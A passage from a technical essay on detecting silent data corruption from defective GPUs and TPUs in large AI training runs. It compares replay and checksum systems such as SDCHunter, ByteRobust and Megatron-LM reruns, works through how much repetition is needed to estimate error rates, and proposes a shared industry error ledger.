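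Kambli's support guide for the cloud provider Crusoe, *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, has a similar weakness. It advises customers to swap machines one at a time until the problem disappears, then run a training job on the suspect machine two or three times and compare the losses. The ByteDance GPU went wrong in one of 50 identical runs, so three runs would have exposed the fault only about 6 percent of the time.

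### What a mismatch proves

If two runs give different results, at least one is wrong, but it takes a third run to tell which. GIMPS likewise repeats a test until two residues match. The decision is reliable only if the runs are independent.

Elsen and colleagues began comparing checksums of the weights on different machines during training, expecting a faulty machine to differ from all the others. Instead, a third of the machines once had one checksum and two thirds had another. It is very unlikely that so many machines made the same error independently.

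The explanation was the all-reduce. Machines in a ring first add up the gradients piece by piece, then pass each finished piece from neighbour to neighbour until every machine has it. If a piece changes on the way, every machine further along the ring receives the wrong version. Depending on where the error occurs, most machines may end up with the wrong weights, and a majority vote would then pick the wrong checksum.

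The choice of chip for the repeat run also matters. The table shows what to expect when engineers repeat a deterministic calculation that gave a suspicious result.

| Cause of the suspicious result | Repeated on the same chip | Repeated on another chip with the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | Different result | Different result |
| Defective device, occasional errors | Usually a different result | Different result |
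| Defective device, same error every time | Same result | Different result |
| Software bug | Same result | Same result |
| Unusual data, no error | Same result | Same result |

Repeating the calculation on the same chip is simpler, because the data is already there. It would expose most faults like those at ByteDance, which were irregular. It can't distinguish a constant hardware error from a software bug or unusual data, but repeating the calculation on a different, healthy chip can.

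Neither kind of repetition separates a software bug from unusual data. GIMPS reduced the risk of missing a bug by shifting the starting value, so that the same program worked on different bits in each run. Training has no equally general method, but engineers could do something similar in the backward pass by doubling the loss. This should exactly double every gradient, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for its format. The repeated pass would then use different exponent bits, and engineers could still compare the results exactly. However, the fraction bits and the forward pass would stay the same, so this would expose far fewer bugs than GIMPS's shift.

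### How SDCHunter narrows the search

Testing every machine separately works only if the fault appears in a job small enough for one machine. Zheng and colleagues instead repeat part of the original training run across the cluster. Their system, SDCHunter, is ByteDance's first hardware check after a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It works as follows:

1. SDCHunter loads a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two replicas, each with half of the data-parallel groups. Both replicas process the same data, so every group in one has a counterpart in the other that should produce the same bits.
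2. It replays fewer than 100 steps. Whenever one pipeline stage passes activations or gradients to the next, SDCHunter computes a hash of them, and it compares the hashes of the two counterparts.
3. If the hashes differ, a third replica on spare healthy machines repeats the calculation. The group that disagrees with the other two is the suspect.
4. The system removes that group's machines, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint.
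5. The suspect group and a healthy one replay the step where the error occurred. This time SDCHunter hashes all the intermediate results, layer by layer. The first one that differs identifies the kernel and the GPU.
6. Engineers test the GPU with hardware diagnostics. If it passes, they repeat the recorded calculation many times to reproduce the error and trace it to a single kernel.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 data-parallel groups and group 17 is the counterpart of group 517. If their hashes first differ in the activations leaving the third pipeline stage, a GPU in that stage of one of the two groups made the error. The third replica shows which group.

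Hashing every intermediate result is very slow, so SDCHunter does this only after the training job has moved to other machines, and only for the suspect group and a reference group.

The coverage given earlier for these boundary hashes, less than 6 percent, is presumably the share of results that are hashed, not the share of faults detected. An error in an unhashed result usually also changes the stage's output, so the next hash can still reveal it.

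Errors in weight gradients are harder to trace, because pipeline stages don't pass these gradients to each other. The all-reduce adds the wrong gradient to the others, and in the next step every group in that replica starts from wrong weights. The boundary hashes then show that one replica has gone wrong, but not which group caused the error. A hash of each group's weight gradients before the all-reduce would identify the group.

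Zheng and colleagues considered using a smaller model for the replay, which would interfere less with normal training. They decided against it because many defective GPUs fail only with the kernels, values and communication order of the original job.

### How well SDCHunter works

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. After an alarm, the training job could resume within an hour. Finding the defective GPU took less than another hour and did not delay the job. Engineers had previously needed several days.

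In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the hashing slowed training by 1.1 to 3.9 percent. Replays slow training further, mostly because the cluster repeats old steps instead of running new ones. If the repeated steps took an hour every eight days, the cluster would lose about 0.5 percent of its working time, compared with the 4 percent estimated earlier for stress testing.

Zheng and colleagues also injected faults by changing numbers during training. SDCHunter detected 91 percent of them, on average three steps after they occurred. Monitoring the loss detected far fewer, and much later. Comparing all intermediate results detected every injected fault, so the 9 percent that SDCHunter missed probably disappeared through rounding or normalization before they reached a hash.

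Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter had 100 percent coverage of real defective GPUs, but this figure is partly circular because they counted only confirmed defective GPUs and often confirmed them with SDCHunter's own replays. A defective GPU that gave correct results in every replay would probably never have been counted. The coverage figures for the other methods in the same comparison, such as 17.5 and 37.5 percent, are all multiples of 2.5 percent, as would be expected if the sample consisted of 40 GPUs, the number SDCHunter had found. If these were the same GPUs, SDCHunter's coverage had to be 100 percent.

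The 91 percent is therefore more informative, although it too leaves out an important limitation. In production, SDCHunter starts only after a visible problem or an alarm from another detection tool, so it can't find a defective GPU whose errors never lead to a replay.

A replay can also fail to reproduce the fault. GPUs with the lowest occurrence rates that Zheng and colleagues measured would probably make no errors in 100 steps, so the one-hour figure for finding a faulty GPU is more plausible for frequent faults than for the rarest ones.

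Close monitoring can make this worse. On the two GPUs where it made errors rarer, it also produced NaNs that had not occurred in the original runs. Monitoring may make errors rarer because the extra work creates pauses between the heavy calculations. The chip would then draw less power and its voltage would be steadier, so a slow signal would be more likely to arrive in time.

The fifth step of SDCHunter relies on this kind of detailed recording. If this step finds no difference, the suspect group may still contain a defective GPU, so it makes sense to keep the machines out of service until engineers have repeated the calculation with less monitoring.

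### Finding one machine among many

ByteDance's older system, ByteRobust, divides the machines into groups in two different ways, but only after simpler remedies have failed. In 19 large training jobs, Wan and colleagues resolved 33 percent of failures by removing machines that live health checks had identified, 23 percent by restarting, and 9 percent by undoing recent code changes. Only the 1.2 percent mentioned earlier required the grouping method, which they call dual-phase replay. Undoing code changes first is useful because a software bug would recur in a replay on other machines.

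In an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, the first round splits them into six groups of four (0 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on). Each group replays the job separately. If machine 13 is faulty, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails.

The second round sorts the machines into six new groups by the remainder when each machine's number is divided by 6. Machine 13 leaves a remainder of 1, so it is grouped with machines 1, 7 and 19. When this group fails, machine 13 is the only machine in both failing groups.

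Two rounds are enough to find a faulty machine in a cluster of any size, provided that no group has more machines than there are groups. For example, if the first round groups machines with four consecutive numbers and the second groups them by their remainder after division by 6, no two machines are together in both rounds, because four consecutive numbers always leave different remainders.

Meta (2025) describes a more familiar method, a binary search with short training runs on smaller and smaller clusters. The search takes five rounds for 24 machines and 11 for 1,200. Each additional round is another chance to miss a fault that doesn't always appear. If a fault has a 90 percent chance of appearing in each round, it will appear in both rounds of ByteRobust's method 81 percent of the time, but in all 11 rounds of a binary search only 31 percent of the time. Meta acknowledges that its method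 depends on reproducing the error, which isn't always possible.

ByteRobust assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, two groups would fail in each round. Machine 14 would also be a suspect, because it shares a group with 13 in the first round and with 20 in the second. Removing all three would still solve the problem and would take only one healthy machine out of service.

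A more serious weakness is that ByteRobust shortens the replay by removing some of the model's layers. It keeps the same tensor and pipeline parallelism, so communication within each group resembles that of the original job. But a model with fewer layers produces different activations, so a fault that depends on particular values may not appear. SDCHunter is safer in this respect because it uses the full model.

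### Immediate reruns at Google and NVIDIA

Google's reports describe replays only briefly. *Gemini*, the report on the first Gemini models, mentions deterministic replay to isolate wrong calculations, programs that scanned idle machines for faults, and spare machines ready to take over. In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

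For *Gemini 2.5*, Google made the replays immediate. When a training step's metrics look suspicious, the system repeats the step and compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip to find the source of the error. It usually needs no more than a few minutes to identify a chip that has started to make occasional errors, which it then removes from the job.

As many as 94 percent of these repetitions revealed no hardware error. So many false alarms would be intolerable if each one stopped training for an hour, but each takes about as long as a single step, so Google could investigate quite weak signs of trouble.

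The report doesn't say which metrics Google monitors, what counts as suspicious, how it computes the checksums or whether the same chips repeat the step. If they do, some of the 94 percent could be constant hardware errors that occurred both times.

NVIDIA publishes its method in detail as part of Megatron-LM, its software for training large language models. According to the documentation page *core.rerun_state_machine*, the program first checks a result such as the loss. If the result is NaN or unexpectedly large, the program repeats the forward and backward passes on the same GPU before updating the weights.

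If the second result differs from the first, the program reports a "transient error". If the results match, it saves a checkpoint and stops, so the job can restart with a different GPU doing the same calculation. A different result on the new GPU means a "persistent error" on the old one. If the result is the same, the program classifies it as correct, meaning it follows from the data and the software.

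The label "transient error" is misleading because it covers every error that doesn't recur immediately on the same GPU, including occasional errors from a defective one. Defective GPUs caused all 18 of AEGIS's incidents, but Megatron-LM would probably have labeled most of them transient if it had detected them. An operator who took the label literally would leave the defective GPU in the cluster.

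The calculations don't have to be deterministic, because the user can set a tolerance. NVIDIA's example allows a difference of 0.1 percent. With that setting, the program would treat losses of 3.000 and 3.002 as the same, even if a hardware error caused the difference.

The program can repeat only the current step, though NVIDIA plans to extend it. Suppose a fault corrupts the weights at step 1,000 and the loss doesn't spike until step 1,005. Both GPUs then start step 1,005 from the same wrong weights and get the same high loss, so the program classifies the loss as correct. SDCHunter avoids this problem if it starts from a checkpoint saved before the error.

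The reruns are off by default, and NVIDIA labels them experimental. Its example settings check the loss for NaNs but not for spikes. If the spike check is turned on, the suggested threshold is ten times the largest loss recorded so far. If that loss were 3, a rerun would start only when the loss exceeded 30. Most of the silent errors described earlier would leave the loss far below that threshold.

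### Repeating work without an alarm

All the replays described so far normally start after something looks wrong, but GIMPS repeated every Lucas-Lehmer test, including those without a reported error. Of AEGIS's 18 incidents, 15 caused no visible failure, so a replay triggered by a crash or a NaN would not have started in those cases.

Replays after an alarm also reveal little about the steps that looked normal. If GIMPS had repeated only flagged runs, it could have found that half of them were wrong, but not that 1.5 percent of the others were wrong too.

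Google's newest training chips repeat some work without waiting for an alarm. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay circuit in the vector unit of Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025. The vector unit handles operations such as softmax and normalization, and consists of many parallel lanes that do the same operation on different numbers. Each instruction has room for several operations, but often some of it is unused. The replay circuit picks operations at random and repeats them in the unused room.

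An even-numbered lane repeats the work of an odd-numbered one. A permanent defect in a single lane can therefore cause a mismatch, even though both lanes are on the same chip. A mismatch doesn't show which lane is defective, but Google removes the whole chip anyway. Jouppi and colleagues report that the circuit doesn't slow the chip down and has repeatedly found defective chips that every other test had missed.

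This is good evidence that repeating runs without an alarm finds more faults, but Jouppi and colleagues don't say how many. The circuit doesn't cover the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic. For those, Ironwood has a built-in test that runs fixed patterns during manufacturing, before deployment and from time to time in service. This test could miss a fault that appears only with certain training data.

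Meituan also looks for silent errors during training. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* says the company runs this check during idle phases of the computation. Lei and colleagues describe it as recomputing attention's backward pass, so it covers only part of each training step.

Among the methods Meta lists as its own is the one closest to a GIMPS double-check. A separate pool of machines, called shadow nodes, repeats randomly chosen training steps from the same checkpoint as the main cluster. If the results differ, training stops. Engineers examine only the machines involved, and training resumes on the others with replacements. As with GIMPS, different hardware does the second calculation, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

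Meta says that shadow nodes require major changes to the training algorithm, more data transfer and extra machines. It doesn't say how many steps it has repeated or how many of them gave a different result. With those two numbers, one could estimate an error rate for training steps that looked normal, as GIMPS did for its unflagged runs.

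## How much repetition would give training an error rate of its own?

GIMPS could estimate that 1.5 percent of its unflagged runs were wrong only because it repeated those runs too. Developers of AI models seldom repeat work that looked normal, so training has no comparable figure. The error rate in *Gemini 2.5* covers only the steps that Google repeated because their metrics looked suspicious. The other 99.75 percent of steps may contain no errors, or more than Google found.

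The closest published case is at ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues regularly repeated whole training tasks on the cluster and always got matching losses. They don't say how many GPU-hours they repeated, so we can't calculate an error rate from their count of zero errors. They also repeated test tasks rather than steps from the real training runs, so the matching losses are evidence that the GPUs worked during the tests, but not that the production results were right.

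The method GIMPS used to measure its rate of silent errors would work for training too, but it would take far more repetition. It addresses a difficulty that the computer scientist Dimitris Gizopoulos describes on the blog Computer Architecture Today, where he asks "how to measure the silence?" and calls measuring the rate of silent errors a contradiction in terms.

### How many repeats it takes

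At an error rate of 1.5 percent per run, 100 double-checks would find 1.5 errors on average, with a 22 percent chance of finding none. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 2,300 double-checks, which is feasible for a project with thousands of volunteers.

An error rate per GPU-hour or per training step is more informative than a rate per run, because nearly all large training runs contain errors. At ByteDance's rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ incidents per GPU-hour, a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs (21.6 million GPU-hours) would have about 11 incidents.

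Suppose the developer repeats a random 1 percent of this run, or 216,000 GPU-hours, on other hardware. The average number of incidents in the sample is

216,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.11

About nine times out of ten, the developer would find no errors, but that result would still set an upper limit on the error rate. If errors occur independently at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. After T hours without an error, the rate is therefore below 3/T with 95 percent confidence, which is known as the rule of three. For 216,000 GPU-hours, this limit is 28 times ByteDance's rate, so it adds almost no information.

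Lowering the limit to 5 × 10⁻⁷ requires repeating 6 million GPU-hours, or 28 percent of the run, without a single mismatch. If the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁷, that sample would contain three errors on average, so the developer would be likely to see no mismatches only if the true rate were well below that. The test makes most sense for work that a system like AEGIS has already checked, where the remaining errors should be rarer.

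GIMPS needed less repetition because its machines were much less reliable. If a typical test took two weeks, an error rate of 1.5 percent per test means one wrong result per 22,000 machine-hours. ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly 90 times as many hours.

Counting steps instead of GPU-hours gives a more manageable number. Google found hardware errors in about 0.015 percent of all steps. To show that the error rate among unflagged steps is no higher, it would have to repeat 20,000 of them without a mismatch, which is 9 percent of a 230,000-step run. About 4.5 percent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were already replays or rollbacks for debugging, so Google could collect such a sample over a few runs.

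### When a few devices make most of the errors

These calculations treat errors as independent, but real errors cluster on a few devices. AEGIS's 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs, and the faulty GPUs would probably have caused more if ByteDance had left them in service. The pattern is even clearer in *Irregular Primes to Two Billion* (Hart, Harvey and Ong, 2016), which describes a number-theory project run on nine computer systems. A handful of desktop machines failed the project's checksum several times a day. The other systems had error-correcting memory, and only one of their nodes ever failed it.

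Defective devices are easier to find when errors cluster on them. At ByteDance's rate, the 90-day run would have about eight defective GPUs. A 1 percent sample would have a 1 percent chance of catching a given one if it made a single error, and a 63 percent chance if it made 100 errors spread over the run. If all eight made 100 errors each, the sample would catch about five of them.

This works only if the sample includes some work from every GPU. Repeating everything that 100 randomly chosen GPUs did takes the same amount of computing, but there is only an 8 percent chance that the 100 include any of the eight defective ones.

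Clustering also makes the error rate harder to estimate. A developer could collect 6 million GPU-hours by repeating 250 days of work from 1,000 GPUs. But if 8 of the cluster's 10,000 GPUs are defective, there is a 43 percent chance that the sample includes none of them. The developer would then find no errors and set the limit for the whole cluster too low. The number of different GPUs in the sample therefore matters as well as the number of hours.

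The often-quoted figure of one chip in 1,000 counts defective chips, not errors. Gizopoulos points out that, by the rule of three, showing that fewer than one chip in 1,000 is defective requires testing 3,000 chips and finding no defects, using a test that never misses one.

No such test exists, because defective devices can have occurrence rates as low as the 10⁻⁸ that Zheng and colleagues measured. The formula used earlier for stress tests, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that a device with occurrence rate p makes at least one error in n replays:

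| Replays | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0.000001% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

The table applies when engineers replay work on a suspect device and wait for it to fail again. In a double-check, a healthy device repeats a step and compares its result with the recorded one. If the recorded result is wrong, one repeat is enough to reveal the error, however rare the fault.

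Double-checking a step later requires a record of its original results. Storing a 64-bit checksum of each group's gradient at every step takes only 1.8 gigabytes for 1,000 data-parallel groups and 230,000 steps. The starting weights are harder to recover because the program saves them only at checkpoints, so the easiest steps to repeat are those right after a checkpoint.

### Three policies for a 90-day run

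The table compares three policies for the run on 10,000 GPUs, which has about 11 incidents. It assumes that the flagged steps take 0.25 percent of the computing, as at Google, and that one in six incidents raises a flag, the same share that led to a visible failure at ByteDance.

| Policy | Extra computing | Incidents found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 100% | About 11 | Errors that occur in both runs, such as software bugs |
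| Repeat only flagged work | 0.25% | About 2 | All errors without a flag |
| Repeat flagged work and a random 1 percent | 1.25% | About 2 | Nearly all errors without a flag, but it helps to estimate their rate |

Repeating everything is hard to justify for training. It would take another 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, while the earlier estimate was that errors lose less than 1 percent of a run's progress. GIMPS had a better reason to repeat everything, because a single wrong squaring could make it miss a prime.

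Random repetition is also an inefficient way to find errors, taking about 2 million GPU-hours per incident found. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86 percent, which added about 300,000 GPU-hours over the whole deployment, or about 17,000 for each of its 18 incidents. Checks like these are a better use of computing when the main goal is to catch errors. Random repetition is useful for measuring what the checks miss.

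A developer can make the sample more efficient by choosing some steps more often than others. For example, it could repeat 10 percent of the steps whose metrics are slightly unusual and 0.5 percent of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each error from the first group 10 times and each from the second 200 times.

Repeating only flagged work appears to take little computation in the table, but the table leaves out finding the cause. By Zheng and colleagues' estimates given earlier, manual debugging takes the equivalent of 2.9 full training runs at one visible error in 10,000 steps, and this amount is inversely proportional to the error rate. One diagnosis therefore takes more than repeating a 1 percent sample if visible errors are rarer than one in 34 steps, and more than repeating the whole run if they are rarer than one in about 3,400.

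Deterministic training cut ByteDance's debugging time by 70 percent. If the estimates are for debugging without it, the two thresholds become about one in 115 steps and one in 11,500. Either way, a developer that waits for visible errors can lose far more time than it would take to repeat a small sample of steps.

The third policy therefore seems the best of the three, ideally with AEGIS-style checks to raise the flags. Its weakness is that one run provides too little data. At 216,000 GPU-hours per run, reaching 6 million would take 28 runs.

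### What a shared error ledger would record

Several developers could reach that number sooner by pooling their results. GIMPS kept its pooled results on its PrimeNet server. The figures from ByteDance, Meta and Google can't be added together because they count different things (incidents, interruptions and steps).

A useful ledger would cover every device, including those that never failed, because a rate also depends on the hours without errors. The entries would need at least the following:

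| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Type and age of the device | Shows which chips fail and when |
| Hours of training | Provides the denominator of the rate |
| Checks run, and the share of operations they covered | Separates reliable devices from poorly checked ones |
| Flags, with the thresholds used | Makes flags from different developers comparable |
| Work repeated, on which device, and whether chosen at random | Keeps flagged and unflagged work apart |
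| Result of the repeat | Shows whether the original was wrong |

A typical entry might describe a one-year-old GPU that had run 2,160 hours of training, with checksums on a tenth of its matrix products and no flags. The developer repeated 22 of those hours, chosen at random, on another GPU and found no mismatch. An error rate for unflagged work would be calculated almost entirely from entries like this one.

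Engineers already have a suitable unit from their work on soft errors, failures per billion device-hours (FIT). ByteDance's rate is about 510 FIT.

The device's age would help settle a disagreement about causes. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of ByteDance's defective GPUs to ageing. However, Meta's Sriram Sankar says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* that when Meta began looking for silent errors, most came from design choices and from defects that manufacturers' tests had missed, and fewer from wear. The two companies may have had different chips, but nobody can tell from separate summaries.

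No public ledger of this kind seems to exist. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) describes the closest effort, a working group at the Open Compute Project. Its members include Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Arm, so it has both the operators and the chipmakers a ledger would need. But its stated aims are to raise awareness, find causes and remedies, work with universities and bring their results into industry, and they don't include a shared count of incidents. The group's call for research drew 19 proposals (Open Compute Project, *OCP's Server Resilience Initiative*).

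*Hardware Error Reporting Standardization*, a draft by Bhimanadhuni, Yang and other engineers from Microsoft, Facebook, Google, HPE and Intel, proposes a common standard for reporting hardware errors. It could be a starting point for the ledger's format, but silent errors produce no hardware report, so the ledger would also have to include the results of checks and repeats.

A ledger could also test vendors' claims. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* promotes sensors from proteanTecs that measure the timing slack left on a chip's signal paths. According to the article, a low reading often precedes silent errors. If so, devices with low readings should have more mismatches when other devices repeat their work.

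The main obstacle is probably commercial. Gizopoulos describes failure rates as valuable trade secrets and doubts that any company wants to announce that its chips return wrong results. Companies do share such data privately, and Sankar says giving field data to chip vendors helped fix a large share of the faults that factory tests had missed. A neutral body could publish only the totals across all companies, which would be enough for an overall error rate but not for comparing chips.

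### What to do with a faulty device's earlier work

Once a device proves defective, everything it calculated before is in doubt. When Hart and colleagues searched for irregular primes, a class of primes linked to the history of Fermat's Last Theorem, they excluded any machine that failed even one checksum and redid all the primes it had handled. They could test each of about 105 million primes separately.

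The checksum couldn't protect results that bad memory damaged after the check, and redoing the work of a few desktop machines took little time. Judged by the checksum's error rate alone, the rule looks stricter than necessary. For each prime p, the checksum combined all the results into one number, which had to leave the same remainder as −4 after division by p. A random error would pass only about once in p times, and most of the primes were in the hundreds of millions or above. Even if every prime beyond the range of earlier searches had produced an error, Hart and colleagues would have expected to miss only 0.13 errors in total.

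The project's researchers also saved ten results for each prime and later recalculated them with a different method. The recalculation took about 15,000 hours, compared with 8.6 million core-hours for the whole project, and revealed no discrepancies.

The same rule would suit small, independent training jobs. In the experiments described earlier, one defective machine ruined two of the six models fine-tuned on it. An operator who found the defect afterwards could repeat all six.

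In a large training run, every step builds on the earlier work of all the devices. If a GPU that has been in the cluster from the start fails on day 60, redoing everything that depended on it means repeating 60 days of training on all 10,000 GPUs.

Returning to a recent checkpoint, as ByteDance does, takes far less compute but may not go back far enough. The time between errors on one of its defective GPUs ranged from seconds to days, so the error that exposed a GPU may not have been its first. Going back three days to be safe would mean repeating 720,000 GPU-hours of training, or 3.3 percent of the 90-day run.

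If gradient checksums were saved during training, engineers could use them to check the GPU's earlier work before deciding. Suppose the GPU took part in 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500. Engineers could load each of the 40 checkpoints, repeat the next step for that GPU's data-parallel group on healthy hardware, and compare the checksums. With 1,000 groups, all 40 repeats would take less than a tenth of the computing for one full training step, plus the time to load the checkpoints.

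If the GPU had corrupted 10 percent of its steps, this check would find at least one wrong result 99 percent of the time. If it had corrupted one step in 1,000, the chance would be only 4 percent. When all 40 results match, it is reasonable to continue training, because the errors were probably rare and most isolated errors fade. When several differ, it is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the first mismatch, even if that loses days of work.
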